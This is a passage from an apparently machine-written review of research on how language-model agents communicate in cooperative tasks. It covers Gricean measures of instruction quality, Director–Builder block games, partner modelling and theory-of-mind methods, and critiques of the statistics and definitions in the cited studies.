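1. It is *admissible*: every fact in U is also in D, and at least one of them is not yet in W. In other words, the instruction is true and says something new.
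2. It is fully *recoverable*: the listener can get all the intended content from it, which means that this ratio equals 1:

|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)|

The numerator is the number of true facts the instruction states. The denominator is the number of things the instruction states plus the number of things in the picture that the board still lacks, with each fact counted once.

Suppose the far wall lacks only a large orange block on the top layer. Four facts are missing: the block's colour, size, layer and cells. "Put a large orange block on the top layer" gives three of them, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. If the Director also named the wrong cells, the score would fall to 3/5, or 0.6. If the Director named the right cells, the score would be 1.

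VanderHoeven and colleagues treat the first condition as strict and the second as a matter of degree. An instruction that fails the first has no correct target for any listener to find. If an instruction only partly meets the second, a capable listener may still work out the move despite gaps or noise in the message.

They prove that an instruction is fully actionable exactly when it obeys all four maxims. Like the theorem about the joint listener, this follows largely from the definitions, since each maxim restates part of the two conditions.

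### Where the definition goes wrong

A Director can raise this ratio by repeating what everyone can see. Suppose the instruction with three of the four facts also mentions that the far left corner is blue, which is true both in the picture and on the board. The top becomes 4 and the bottom 5, so the score rises from 0.75 to 0.8, although the Builder still lacks a fact it needs to place the orange block. Enough repetition of this kind would bring the score arbitrarily close to 1.

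The full proof in the appendix doesn't fix this. It defines "padding" as stating something that isn't in the speaker's picture, which is the same condition as breaking the maxim of quality. The proof therefore leaves out the part of Grice's quantity maxim that warns against saying too much.

Like the quantity condition, the ratio also unrealistically requires a Director to state everything its wall still lacks. If the far wall lacks two blocks, eight facts are missing, so a perfect description of one block scores only 4/8, or 0.5. The message that left out the cells scores higher, at 0.75, even though the Builder would have to guess with that message and can act on the perfect description.

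In the appendix, VanderHoeven and colleagues refine the ratio by leaving out missing facts that the Director has already stated. This helps only a little, because a Director who described nine missing small blocks perfectly, one per turn, would still score 1/9 on the first turn and 1/8 on the second, and would reach 1 only with the last block. The refinement also leaves out a stated fact even if the Builder misunderstood it, as happened with "second level".

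If the ratio counted only the facts needed for the next move, a full description of the orange block would score 1 no matter how many other blocks were missing. Discouraging repetition would require an addition, such as the cost term in the RSA model.

A speaker can also have a good reason to leave a fact out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the problems to come. One assistant took account of the briefing and could shorten "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" for someone who already expected that problem. People understood such alerts almost as reliably as full ones. They also detected more problems than people whose assistant described every problem in full, though the assistant that used the briefing also chose more carefully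 which problems to mention. The ratio would give "battery low" a lower score for omitting the drone, because it treats a fact as known only if it is public.

Finally, as long as the wall is missing something, an instruction that meets the second condition also meets the first, because the ratio can reach 1 only if the instruction contains every missing fact and nothing from outside the picture.

Ambiguity causes a similar overlap. The definition counts the facts in every reading of a message. If there are two blue blocks, "beside the blue one" therefore adds a false fact, which makes the message inadmissible as well as hard to recover. VanderHoeven and colleagues predict that untrue and irrelevant instructions will cause failed moves, while overlong, incomplete and ambiguous ones will cause moves that are legal but wrong. The prediction is reasonable, but their formulas don't imply it.

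### How much the teams built

Each test used 20 structures and lasted 20 turns. Some games began with an empty board and others with one or two layers, or one Director's wall, already in place. The boards were about 30% complete on average at the start, so the main measure is the percentage-point gain in completion.

The lone Builder that could see every picture gained 62 to 64 points and completed 92 to 93% of the structure. Teams with Directors in which everyone could see every picture gained only 10.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini, 16.1 with GPT-5.4 mini and 12.8 with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. When the pictures were private, a GPT-4.1 mini Builder gained 5.8 points with GPT-4.1 mini Directors, which is little more than one correct cell in 20 turns, and 7.9 points with GPT-5.4 mini Directors.

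Most of the loss came before anyone's information was private. When GPT-5.4 mini played every role, hiding the pictures reduced the gain further, from 16.1 to 6.5 points. For teams of only GPT-4.1 mini, the drop from 10.1 to 5.8 points is within the margin of error. Communication doesn't explain all of the larger drop, because the lone Builder also had its list of checked moves.

Results depended heavily on the starting board. In 200 further games that VanderHoeven and colleagues ran to collect training data, GPT-4.1 mini teams gained an average of 28 points when they started from an empty board. When the first two layers were already correct, the teams undid more good work than they added and lost an average of 5 points.

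### Literal and pragmatic Builders

The researchers then varied the Builder's prompt to change how it read instructions. In a *literal* prompt, they told it to "read each director's message at face value" and ignore what the Director might have intended. In a *pragmatic* prompt, they told it to draw inferences and consider which Director had been most informative and whether anything was misleading, off-topic or unclear. A base prompt contained no guidance on interpretation.

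They ran each version with and without a *move-exploration tool*, which interprets each Director's instruction separately and estimates how far the resulting move would advance the goal. The Builder then makes the move with the highest estimate. The table shows the average gains with GPT-4.1 mini as the Builder.

| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1 mini Directors, with tool | Without tool | GPT-5.4 mini Directors, with tool | Without tool |
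|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

The pragmatic prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points with the tool and GPT-4.1 mini Directors (p ≈ 0.05), but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4 mini Directors (p ≈ 0.74). VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 mini is a fairly literal listener by default, and that GPT-5.4 mini writes messages clear enough for such a listener.

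That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The researchers made eight comparisons between the base prompt and the other two, and only this one was significant at the 0.05 level. If the prompts made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three. Without the tool, the pragmatic prompt did slightly worse than the base prompt with both Director models.

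Rewording the prompts also changed which Builder gained more. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini in every role, a second pair of prompts gave gains of 6.8 points for the pragmatic Builder and 4.5 for the literal one. A third pair gave 4.8 for the pragmatic Builder and 9.3 for the literal one. VanderHoeven and colleagues report that the trends held after rewording, which is true of the tool's benefit but not of the benefit of pragmatic reading.

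### What the move-exploration tool adds

The tool had a much more consistent effect. It raised the average gain in all six comparisons in the table, and in three more with GPT-5.4 mini in every role. Seven of the nine improvements were statistically significant.

With this tool, the Builder seems to get a score based on an answer it isn't supposed to see. Under the prompt that Nath and colleagues published for the tool, the Builder must simulate each instruction and submit the result with the highest "progress", which measures closeness to the finished structure. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe the tool as an approximation of what a pragmatic listener should do, but a pragmatic listener has only the speaker's words and the shared context.

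If so, the tool helps the Builder more by revealing part of the answer than by improving its interpretation of the Directors. The Builder can learn from it that one of three instructions would be a mistake, even when nothing in the wording suggests that. A fairer test would let the Builder try out interpretations and learn only which moves are legal.

Even with this help, the best of these teams gained less than nine points. The tool can compare only the moves the Directors suggest, so it can't help on a turn when all three suggestions are bad.

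### Training Directors on messages that worked

The other way to help a literal listener is to improve the speaker. VanderHoeven and colleagues took 6,201 pairs of messages from the 200 training games. In each pair, the preferred message was the one the Builder had acted on, and the other came from a different Director on the same turn. They used the pairs to train small open models as Directors in three ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate the preferred messages. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and a variant called IPO also teach it to make the preferred message more likely than the other.

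The training made messages more accurate. In a sample of games, a GPT-4.1 mini judge checked whether each message named a block from the Director's picture and gave the right size and layer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of correct details rose from 57% to 85% with imitation, 88% with DPO and 96% with IPO. These scores may be too high, because the trained models were imitating messages that GPT-4.1 mini had written. When GPT-5.4 mini judged the same sample, it scored the IPO version at 79% overall and marked the layer correct only 49% of the time, compared with 90% when GPT-4.1 mini was the judge.

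This barely increased how much the teams built. With a GPT-5.4 mini Builder, most changes in completion were within the margin of error. With a GPT-4.1 mini Builder, imitation often lowered completion slightly, and DPO recovered the loss mainly when the Builder had a literal or pragmatic prompt. A Llama Director trained with IPO kept telling the Builder to place and remove the same few blocks.

How the researchers chose the preference pairs may explain some of this. A Builder can act on only one message per turn, so if all three Directors gave good instructions, two of those instructions still entered the training data as bad examples. A wrong message could also be the preferred one if the Builder had followed it.

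### Four maxims as predictors of failure

VanderHoeven and colleagues next looked at which faults in an instruction led to bad moves. The Directors were GPT-5.4 mini and four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Builder had the pragmatic prompt and the tool. A move counted as a success if the game accepted it, and a question counted as a failure. A separate correctness score ran from 0 to 6.

| Maxim | How they measured it | GPT-4.1 mini Builder | GPT-5.4 mini Builder |
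|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Number of correct details in the message, correlated with correctness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Relation | Successful moves when the Builder followed another Director, compared with one whose wall was already finished | 73% and 48% | 82% and 65% |
| Quantity | Length of the message, correlated with failure | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Manner | Successful removals without and with two instructions in one message | 100% and 98% | 99% and 99% |

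They rank the faults by severity in the table's order, with inaccuracy as the worst. They base this ranking on each effect's statistical significance, which is a poor measure of severity because it also depends on the amount of data. A correlation of 0.06 needs nearly 3,000 observations to reach the level they report for quality (p < 0.001). Their main comparison for relation has only five pairs of averages, one per Director model, so even a large effect can look less certain.

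Irrelevance had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 25 percentage points with one Builder and 17 with the other. The effects aren't all measured on the same scale, but the correlation of 0.06 or 0.07 for inaccuracy is tiny. Inaccuracy may still matter more than that suggests, because VanderHoeven and colleagues also found that moves were more likely to succeed when the message had more details right. Getting the size right seemed especially important.

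The rules of the game partly explain why irrelevance does harm. Every stack on a finished wall is already at the three-block limit, so nobody can add a block there. More than 70% of placements still succeeded when the Builder followed a Director with a finished wall, so the Builder must have put those blocks somewhere else.

VanderHoeven and colleagues report that long messages hurt the GPT-4.1 mini Builder, with a p-value of about 0.007, but that figure matches a correlation of −0.07 in their appendix, which means that longer messages failed slightly *less* often. For the untrained Qwen model, whose longest message ran to 601 words, longer messages showed a weak tendency to fail more often, but it wasn't statistically significant. Length is also a crude measure of whether a message says too much, since a long message may be full of useful facts and a short one may repeat something the Builder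 knows.

The test of manner barely involved ambiguity. A Director who clearly asks for two things has left the Builder a choice, but each request has only one meaning. An instruction such as "Put it beside the blue one", given with two blue blocks in view, would be a better test. The success rates were also so close to 100% that there was little room to detect any effect.

### A capable listener can hide a poor speaker

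The stronger Builder, GPT-5.4 mini, made fewer failed moves than GPT-4.1 mini but not many more good ones. It scored 0 to 1, meaning that its move failed or it asked a question, 9% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both scored at least 5 out of 6 on only about a quarter of their moves. GPT-5.4 mini was better at finding a legal move when the instruction was bad, but that move was not necessarily the one the Director meant. The scoring encourages this, because a question earns 1 point and any legal move earns at least 2, even if it is wrong.

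Listeners can do much better when the context gives them more information. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in *Theory of Mind in Action* with a task called Instruction Inference. A simulated person walks through a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems, then asks an agent for help. The agent must infer which gem the person wants and plan how to get it.

In one scenario, the person stops at a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door further on also blocks the way to the gem, so the person needs two red keys. An agent that brings both makes up for the person having asked for only one.

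Of the 20 scenarios, eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. Saad and colleagues gave the models two kinds of prompt. One had two worked examples and nearly the same information as the 52 people in the study received. The other had seven, with step-by-step reasoning, and extra rules requiring the model to infer the person's goal.

| Agent | Identified the goal, two worked problems | Identified the goal, seven examples | Fully correct plan, seven examples |
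|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 30% |

People identified the goal 80% of the time and gave a fully correct plan 71% of the time, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 matched them only when the models had more help. The comparison is also rough because, with 20 scenarios, each answer is worth five percentage points. The scores include the clear instructions, so they are an imperfect measure of how well the models handled unclear ones.

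The models were poor at judging whether an instruction needed repair. With two worked problems, GPT-4o labelled all 20 instructions unclear. With seven examples, it still mislabelled five of the eight clear ones. It could often repair an unclear instruction without being able to tell unclear instructions from clear ones, so its success would give the speaker little useful feedback.

Saad and colleagues chose faults that a listener can plausibly repair. Their earlier paper, *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025), sorted unclear instructions into incomplete, invalid, irrelevant and ambiguous ones, and Instruction Inference leaves out the invalid and irrelevant ones. Its results are therefore consistent with the claim by VanderHoeven and colleagues that no listener can recover a target from an instruction that never had one. The agent could also see the gems and watch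 where the person walked, which are clues that a Builder lacks.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that models which judge an item correctly as listeners don't generally do better on that item as speakers. In a team of copies of one model, the listener may be compensating for the speaker's mistakes.

This works only when the speaker's omissions are predictable. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had models build with blocks for two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, a listener would naturally guess that those are blue too. Such guesses were always right for one speaker but wrong for the other in eight of the 12 unclear instructions.

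With the reliable speaker, GPT-5.1 filled the gaps as intended 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. A score based on the finished blocks would hardly distinguish this speaker from one who spelled everything out.

Bila and colleagues then let the models ask questions. The models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The best policy was to guess with the reliable speaker and ask the unreliable one. With the unreliable speaker, the natural guess would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking and then building correctly would earn 5.

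None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and got 73% of the structures right. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, roughly one per unclear instruction, and Claude asked the reliable speaker 8.5 and the unreliable one 9.5. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker, so they could notice the difference but didn't use it when deciding whether to ask. A Director paired with GPT-5.1 would rarely learn that its instructions had gaps, while one paired with Gemini would get a question about nearly every gap, including the harmless ones.

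## Giving an agent an explicit model of its partner

A Director whose Builder seldom asks questions has to find the gaps in its instructions itself. Researchers have tried to help by making the speaker's model of its partner explicit, in four main ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written belief record | The old record and the latest messages | An updated record, which the agent reads before acting | An update every turn, plus space in the prompt |
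| Prompt to predict the partner's reaction | The conversation and what the agent knows about its partner | A prediction or a note of advice | More text, or an extra model call per message |
| Separate scoring of candidate messages | Several drafts and the intended meaning | A score for each draft | Calls to write the drafts and to score each one |
| Training on messages that worked | Past messages and their results | A speaker with new habits | A large cost in advance, then nothing extra per message |

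Each of these methods could improve a team's results even if the agent's model of its partner were wrong. A record also gives the agent a memory, a prediction step gives it more time to think, and a list of drafts gives it more options to choose from.

### A belief record that worked as a memory

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test, a text-based game in which three agents search five rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team must cut one to three coloured wires in the right order. Each agent carries cutters for two of the three colours and sees only the room it is in. In some games, the agents kept a written record of task facts, such as what each room contained, and updated it after every observation.

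Teams of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) always earned the full 90 points, but keeping the record reduced their average time from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. It also reduced the share of actions that broke the rules, such as moving to a room with no connecting hallway, from 28% to 14%. A central planning program with full information needed six rounds.

The agents also got better at answering questions about their teammates. After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether a particular teammate knew about the result. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. On harder questions about what the teammate believed the agent knew, accuracy rose only from 64% to 69%.

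But the record described the rooms and bombs, not the teammates. Without it, the agents could look back only two rounds, so they forgot what they had found and sometimes made up a bomb's colours. The record mainly helped them remember. This could also have improved their answers about teammates, since an agent that has forgotten what a room contains can hardly work out who else knows. Li and colleagues propose adding the teammates' knowledge to the record as a later step. They ran only three games per condition, though a difference of 16 rounds is large compared with the variation between games.

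### Coaching agents that have secrets to keep

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, tested records that describe an agent's partners. They wrote 160 workplace scenarios for teams of three to five agents, which can message everyone or send private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the personnel agent must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave.

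The researchers compared three additions to a basic prompt:

- *CoT-Privacy* has the agent check its progress, what to share or request, which channel to use and whether its message would leak a secret. It doesn't model the other agents.
- *ToM-Coach* makes a separate call to the same model before each turn. The call reads the conversation as the agent has seen it and returns a note on what the others want, what they think of the agent and which secrets are at risk. It keeps nothing between turns.
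- *ToM-Belief* keeps a record of what each of the others knows, doesn't know and wants. It also lists which facts the agent has shared and which it still needs. A model call updates the record each turn from the new messages.

The main measure, InfoMgmt, runs from 0 to 1. It combines scores for sharing the right facts, asking the right agent, getting the needed facts early and avoiding serious leaks.

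| Model | Basic prompt | CoT-Privacy | ToM-Coach | ToM-Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

In their abstract, YS and colleagues say ToM-Coach raised GPT-4o's InfoMgmt score from 15% to 40%. In their full results, however, GPT-4o scored 40% with ToM-Belief and only 32% with ToM-Coach. ToM-Coach was better at preventing leaks, cutting GPT-4o's rate of serious privacy violations from 9.2% to 1.9%.

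InfoMgmt is the geometric mean of four part scores, so a conversation that scores zero on one part scores zero overall, and a score of 40% doesn't mean that four in ten scenarios went well. Taking the geometric mean of GPT-4o's average scores on the four parts gives a smaller rise than the published one, from about 0.31 to 0.50. Much of the published increase therefore probably comes from fewer conversations scoring zero on some part. Across all six models, the share of conversations in which nobody learned anything they needed fell from 15.5% to 4.7% with ToM-Belief.

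CoT-Privacy, a checklist that ignores the partners, helps to show how much of the gain came from structure alone. Averaged over the six models, the score was 0.32 with the basic prompt, 0.37 with CoT-Privacy, 0.41 with ToM-Coach and 0.45 with ToM-Belief. The checklist thus produced about 60% of ToM-Coach's gain and over 40% of ToM-Belief's. Partner modelling doesn't account for all of the remaining gain either, because both ToM methods use an extra model call every turn, and part of ToM-Belief's record is a to-do list for the agent itself.

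The checklist was sometimes better than ToM-Coach at getting agents to ask questions. It raised GPT-4o's score for asking the right agent from 0.15 to 0.25, whereas ToM-Coach raised it only to 0.18. ToM-Belief did best, at 0.27. Even GPT-5 never scored above 0.29. Most useful exchanges came in the first four rounds of conversations that lasted about 18 rounds.

The sharing scores are less informative about whether agents can judge what a partner lacks, because each agent's prompt lists the facts it may share, and a map shows it which role is likely to know what. A Director gets no such list.

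### Scoring drafts with a simulated listener

*On the Same Wavelength?* tests a ToM listener more directly. The speaker's target is a position from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as short and long, and the system uses separate calls to score 32 clues to that position.

The table shows the average distance between the target and the listener's guess for clues by Qwen3 32B, so lower is better.

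| Listener | Direct clue | Clue after written reasoning | Scored clue | Scored clue after reasoning | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

When the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", Qwen's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84 on average. With scoring, it chose "novella", which they placed at 49.

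Scoring helped people by 3.6 points, and written reasoning by 1.3. Extra drafts alone can't explain this, because a clue picked at random from the 32 should be no better than a direct one. The scores must have contained some information about how listeners would react. But simply asking the model which clue was best might have produced part of the benefit.

When Qwen was also the listener, scoring improved results by 6.7 points, nearly twice the gain with people. Qwen guessed better from its own scored clues than from the human clues, whereas people guessed better from the human clues. The simulated listener was a copy of Qwen, so it predicted Qwen's guesses better than it predicted anyone else's. Testing with one model in both roles will therefore exaggerate how much candidate scoring would help with a different partner.

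Earlier listener networks had a related problem. The speaker in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) had only its own view of the scene for judging whether its partner would identify an object, but this rough check still helped.

A system can instead describe its audience before simulating their reactions. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe a 2023 system that helps people word messages. It uses separate model calls to produce advice, write drafts, profile the likely audiences and simulate their reactions, then recommends the best draft. Human judges rated its messages higher than those from versions with steps removed. This is fair evidence that the steps help, but the judges rated the wording and didn't have to act on it.

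Writing and scoring 32 drafts for every message takes a lot of compute. Training can move that computation up front, but only if the examples are good. VanderHoeven and colleagues trained Directors on messages that a Builder had acted on, which made the messages more accurate but barely increased how much the teams built. The small Hanabi model, which learned from ratings of every available move, improved far more. A trained speaker also communicates the same way with every partner unless its training includes different partners and some way to tell them apart.

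### Updating the partner model over a whole dialogue

The basic RSA model covers a single message. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends it to conversations in which both sides have private information and take turns speaking.

One of their tests uses a row of cards, each marked with a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One player sees the letters, the other sees the numbers, and together they have to find the card marked A1. A message can only name a position in the row.

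Each player keeps a probability for every set of private facts m that the partner might have. After each message u from the partner, the player updates it:

new belief(m) ∝ old belief(m) × S(u | m, earlier messages)

S is the probability that a speaker who knew m would have sent that message at that point. Suppose there are three cards and all eight rows of letters are equally likely. The letter player names the position of an A at random, or any position if there are none. (This ignores what the other player can work out from the numbers.) If the letter player says "two", the chance that the second card is an A rises from 50% to 87.5%. The chance that each of the other cards is an A falls from 50% to about 31%, because a player with several As might well have named a different one.

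The speaker also has a belief about the listener's private facts. It scores each possible message by how well the listener would then find the answer, averaged over what the listener might know. This is partner modelling in a strict sense, because the scores depend directly on that belief.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of cards, because each pass has to consider every combination of the two players' private facts, the possible answers and the possible messages. With three cards there are 8 × 8 × 4 × 3, or 768, combinations, and with ten there are about 115 million. The block puzzle would be far worse, because if each of the nine cells on a wall could be any of five colours, a single Director's picture would have nearly two million possibilities, even ignoring block sizes.

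The method is more practical when there are few possibilities to consider. Estienne and colleagues also applied it to doctor-patient conversations built from templates, using a language model to supply the initial probability of each message. In both settings, they report more consistent and collaborative behaviour than with existing methods.

### A partner's ability and a partner's knowledge

The cleanest way to isolate partner modelling is to keep the number of model calls the same and change only what the speaker is told about its partner. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 fairly hard maths problems. A sender wrote guidance on each problem for a solver, and the sender's prompt either named the solver's model or mentioned only "another agent".

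Naming the solver to the sender usually helped. Weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, improved by up to 10%, while strong ones, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, hardly changed. The senders tended to give weaker solvers more structured explanations, such as ones with bullet points. Naming the solver made little difference when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sender, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its explanations already being good.

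An extra call can't explain this gain, because none was made. But naming any weak model might have prompted a clearer explanation, regardless of who was going to read it. Giving the sender a false name for the reader would be a good way to test this.

A Director can infer something about the solver's *ability* from its name, but it also needs to know about its partner's *knowledge*. If the Builder is GPT-4o mini, the Director might sensibly explain that it counts layers from the bottom, but it can't infer from the name whether the Builder has read a colleague's last message. A Director that overestimates its partner's ability gives instructions that are too hard to follow. If it overestimates the partner's knowledge, it leaves out facts the partner needs, and simplifying the instructions won't supply them.

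Ability is probably the easier of the two to model, because it changes little during a conversation, and people also seem to adjust better to stable facts about a listener. But giving the sender a model's name helps only if the sender has learned something about that model. If the partner was released after the sender's training ended, the sender may need a description of it instead.

### When partners reason at mismatched depths

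Even an agent that reasons carefully about its partner can misjudge how much the partner reasons in return. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. A level-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's choice. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1.

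In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B and score only if they choose differently. They can't talk. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- A level-0 agent reacts to the failure by switching to B.
- A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Two level-1 agents both stay and fail again. Two level-0 agents both switch, and so do a level-0 and a level-2 agent. Agents succeed only when their levels are one apart, which Mu and colleagues call "aligned". Over 15 rounds, aligned pairs scored the maximum of 75 points and the others scored zero. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, aligned pairs needed 44 to 51 steps on average and the others needed 84 to 100.

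The researchers then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts what a partner at each of the three levels would do and gives more weight to the level whose predictions have been right most often. This takes up to seven model calls per move. With partners at a fixed level, the agent scored 70 to 75 points. When two copies that always relied on the most accurate level were paired, they scored zero, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. A version that chose among the levels with some randomness scored about 68 when paired with its copy.

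The problem is less serious when there is more than one good response. In a game with three choices and more random agents, aligned pairs averaged between 47 and 74 points and other pairs between 41 and 66. In the cooking game with a mix of partners, the adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps, while a reinforcement learning agent with no explicit model of its partner took 49.

These agents were choosing actions, and a message such as "I'll take A" would have solved the first game. The same kind of mismatch can still occur in conversation, for example, when a speaker in the three-face game says only "glasses", expecting the listener to infer the rest, but the listener takes the word literally.

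### Partner models that left the score unchanged

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) switched two modules on and off in a game where three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts. One module had each agent predict its colleagues' actions. The other had each agent write down its own beliefs about the game, and a logic program then checked those beliefs for contradictions.

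GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in every version, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it had the modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the predictions about colleagues and got worse when the researchers added the belief module. Less capable models often mispredicted their colleagues and coordinated badly as a result. The evidence is limited because Kostka and Chudziak report no significance tests. The logic program also gave agents up to three attempts to correct their beliefs, so an improvement with the belief module could come from the written record, the error checking or the extra attempts.

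A good partner model may also be of little use to an agent that thinks only about its next message. Das, Duff and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, designed a system, not built on a language model, that alerts a person monitoring drones. It allows for the chance that the person misses an alert:

new belief = attention × truth + (1 − attention) × old belief

If the person thinks there is a 30% chance that a battery is low and has an 80% chance of taking in an alert about it, the system raises its estimate of that belief to 86% after sending the alert. The system worked well only when it combined a realistic model of the person's awareness with planning several alerts ahead. That planning takes a lot of computation, since ten possible alerts over four steps make up to 10,000 sequences.

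Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a partner model with people in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). 68 participants made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Each person played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with one that didn't. Every 75 steps of a 500-step game, the module summarised the person's habits and plans and suggested how the agent should adapt.

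The module had no significant effect on the team's score. When neither side could send messages, the average best score was 180.8 with the module and 177.2 without it. When only the person could, it was 168.5 with the module and 175.6 without. Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game because clicking the message buttons distracted them from cooking.

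People nevertheless felt that the agent with the module understood them better, although nobody had told them which agent had it. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Participants judged understanding mainly by whether the agent's actions fitted in with theirs, for example, whether it avoided repeating a job they were already doing.

In a separate test with a rule-based teammate, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this improvement significant, but they ran only ten games per version and the scores varied widely. A Welch's t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.12.

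The kitchen was also a poor test of whether tracking a partner's knowledge helps. Both cooks could see every ingredient, order and progress bar, so the agent had almost no private facts to pass on, though it could still help by predicting what the person would do next.
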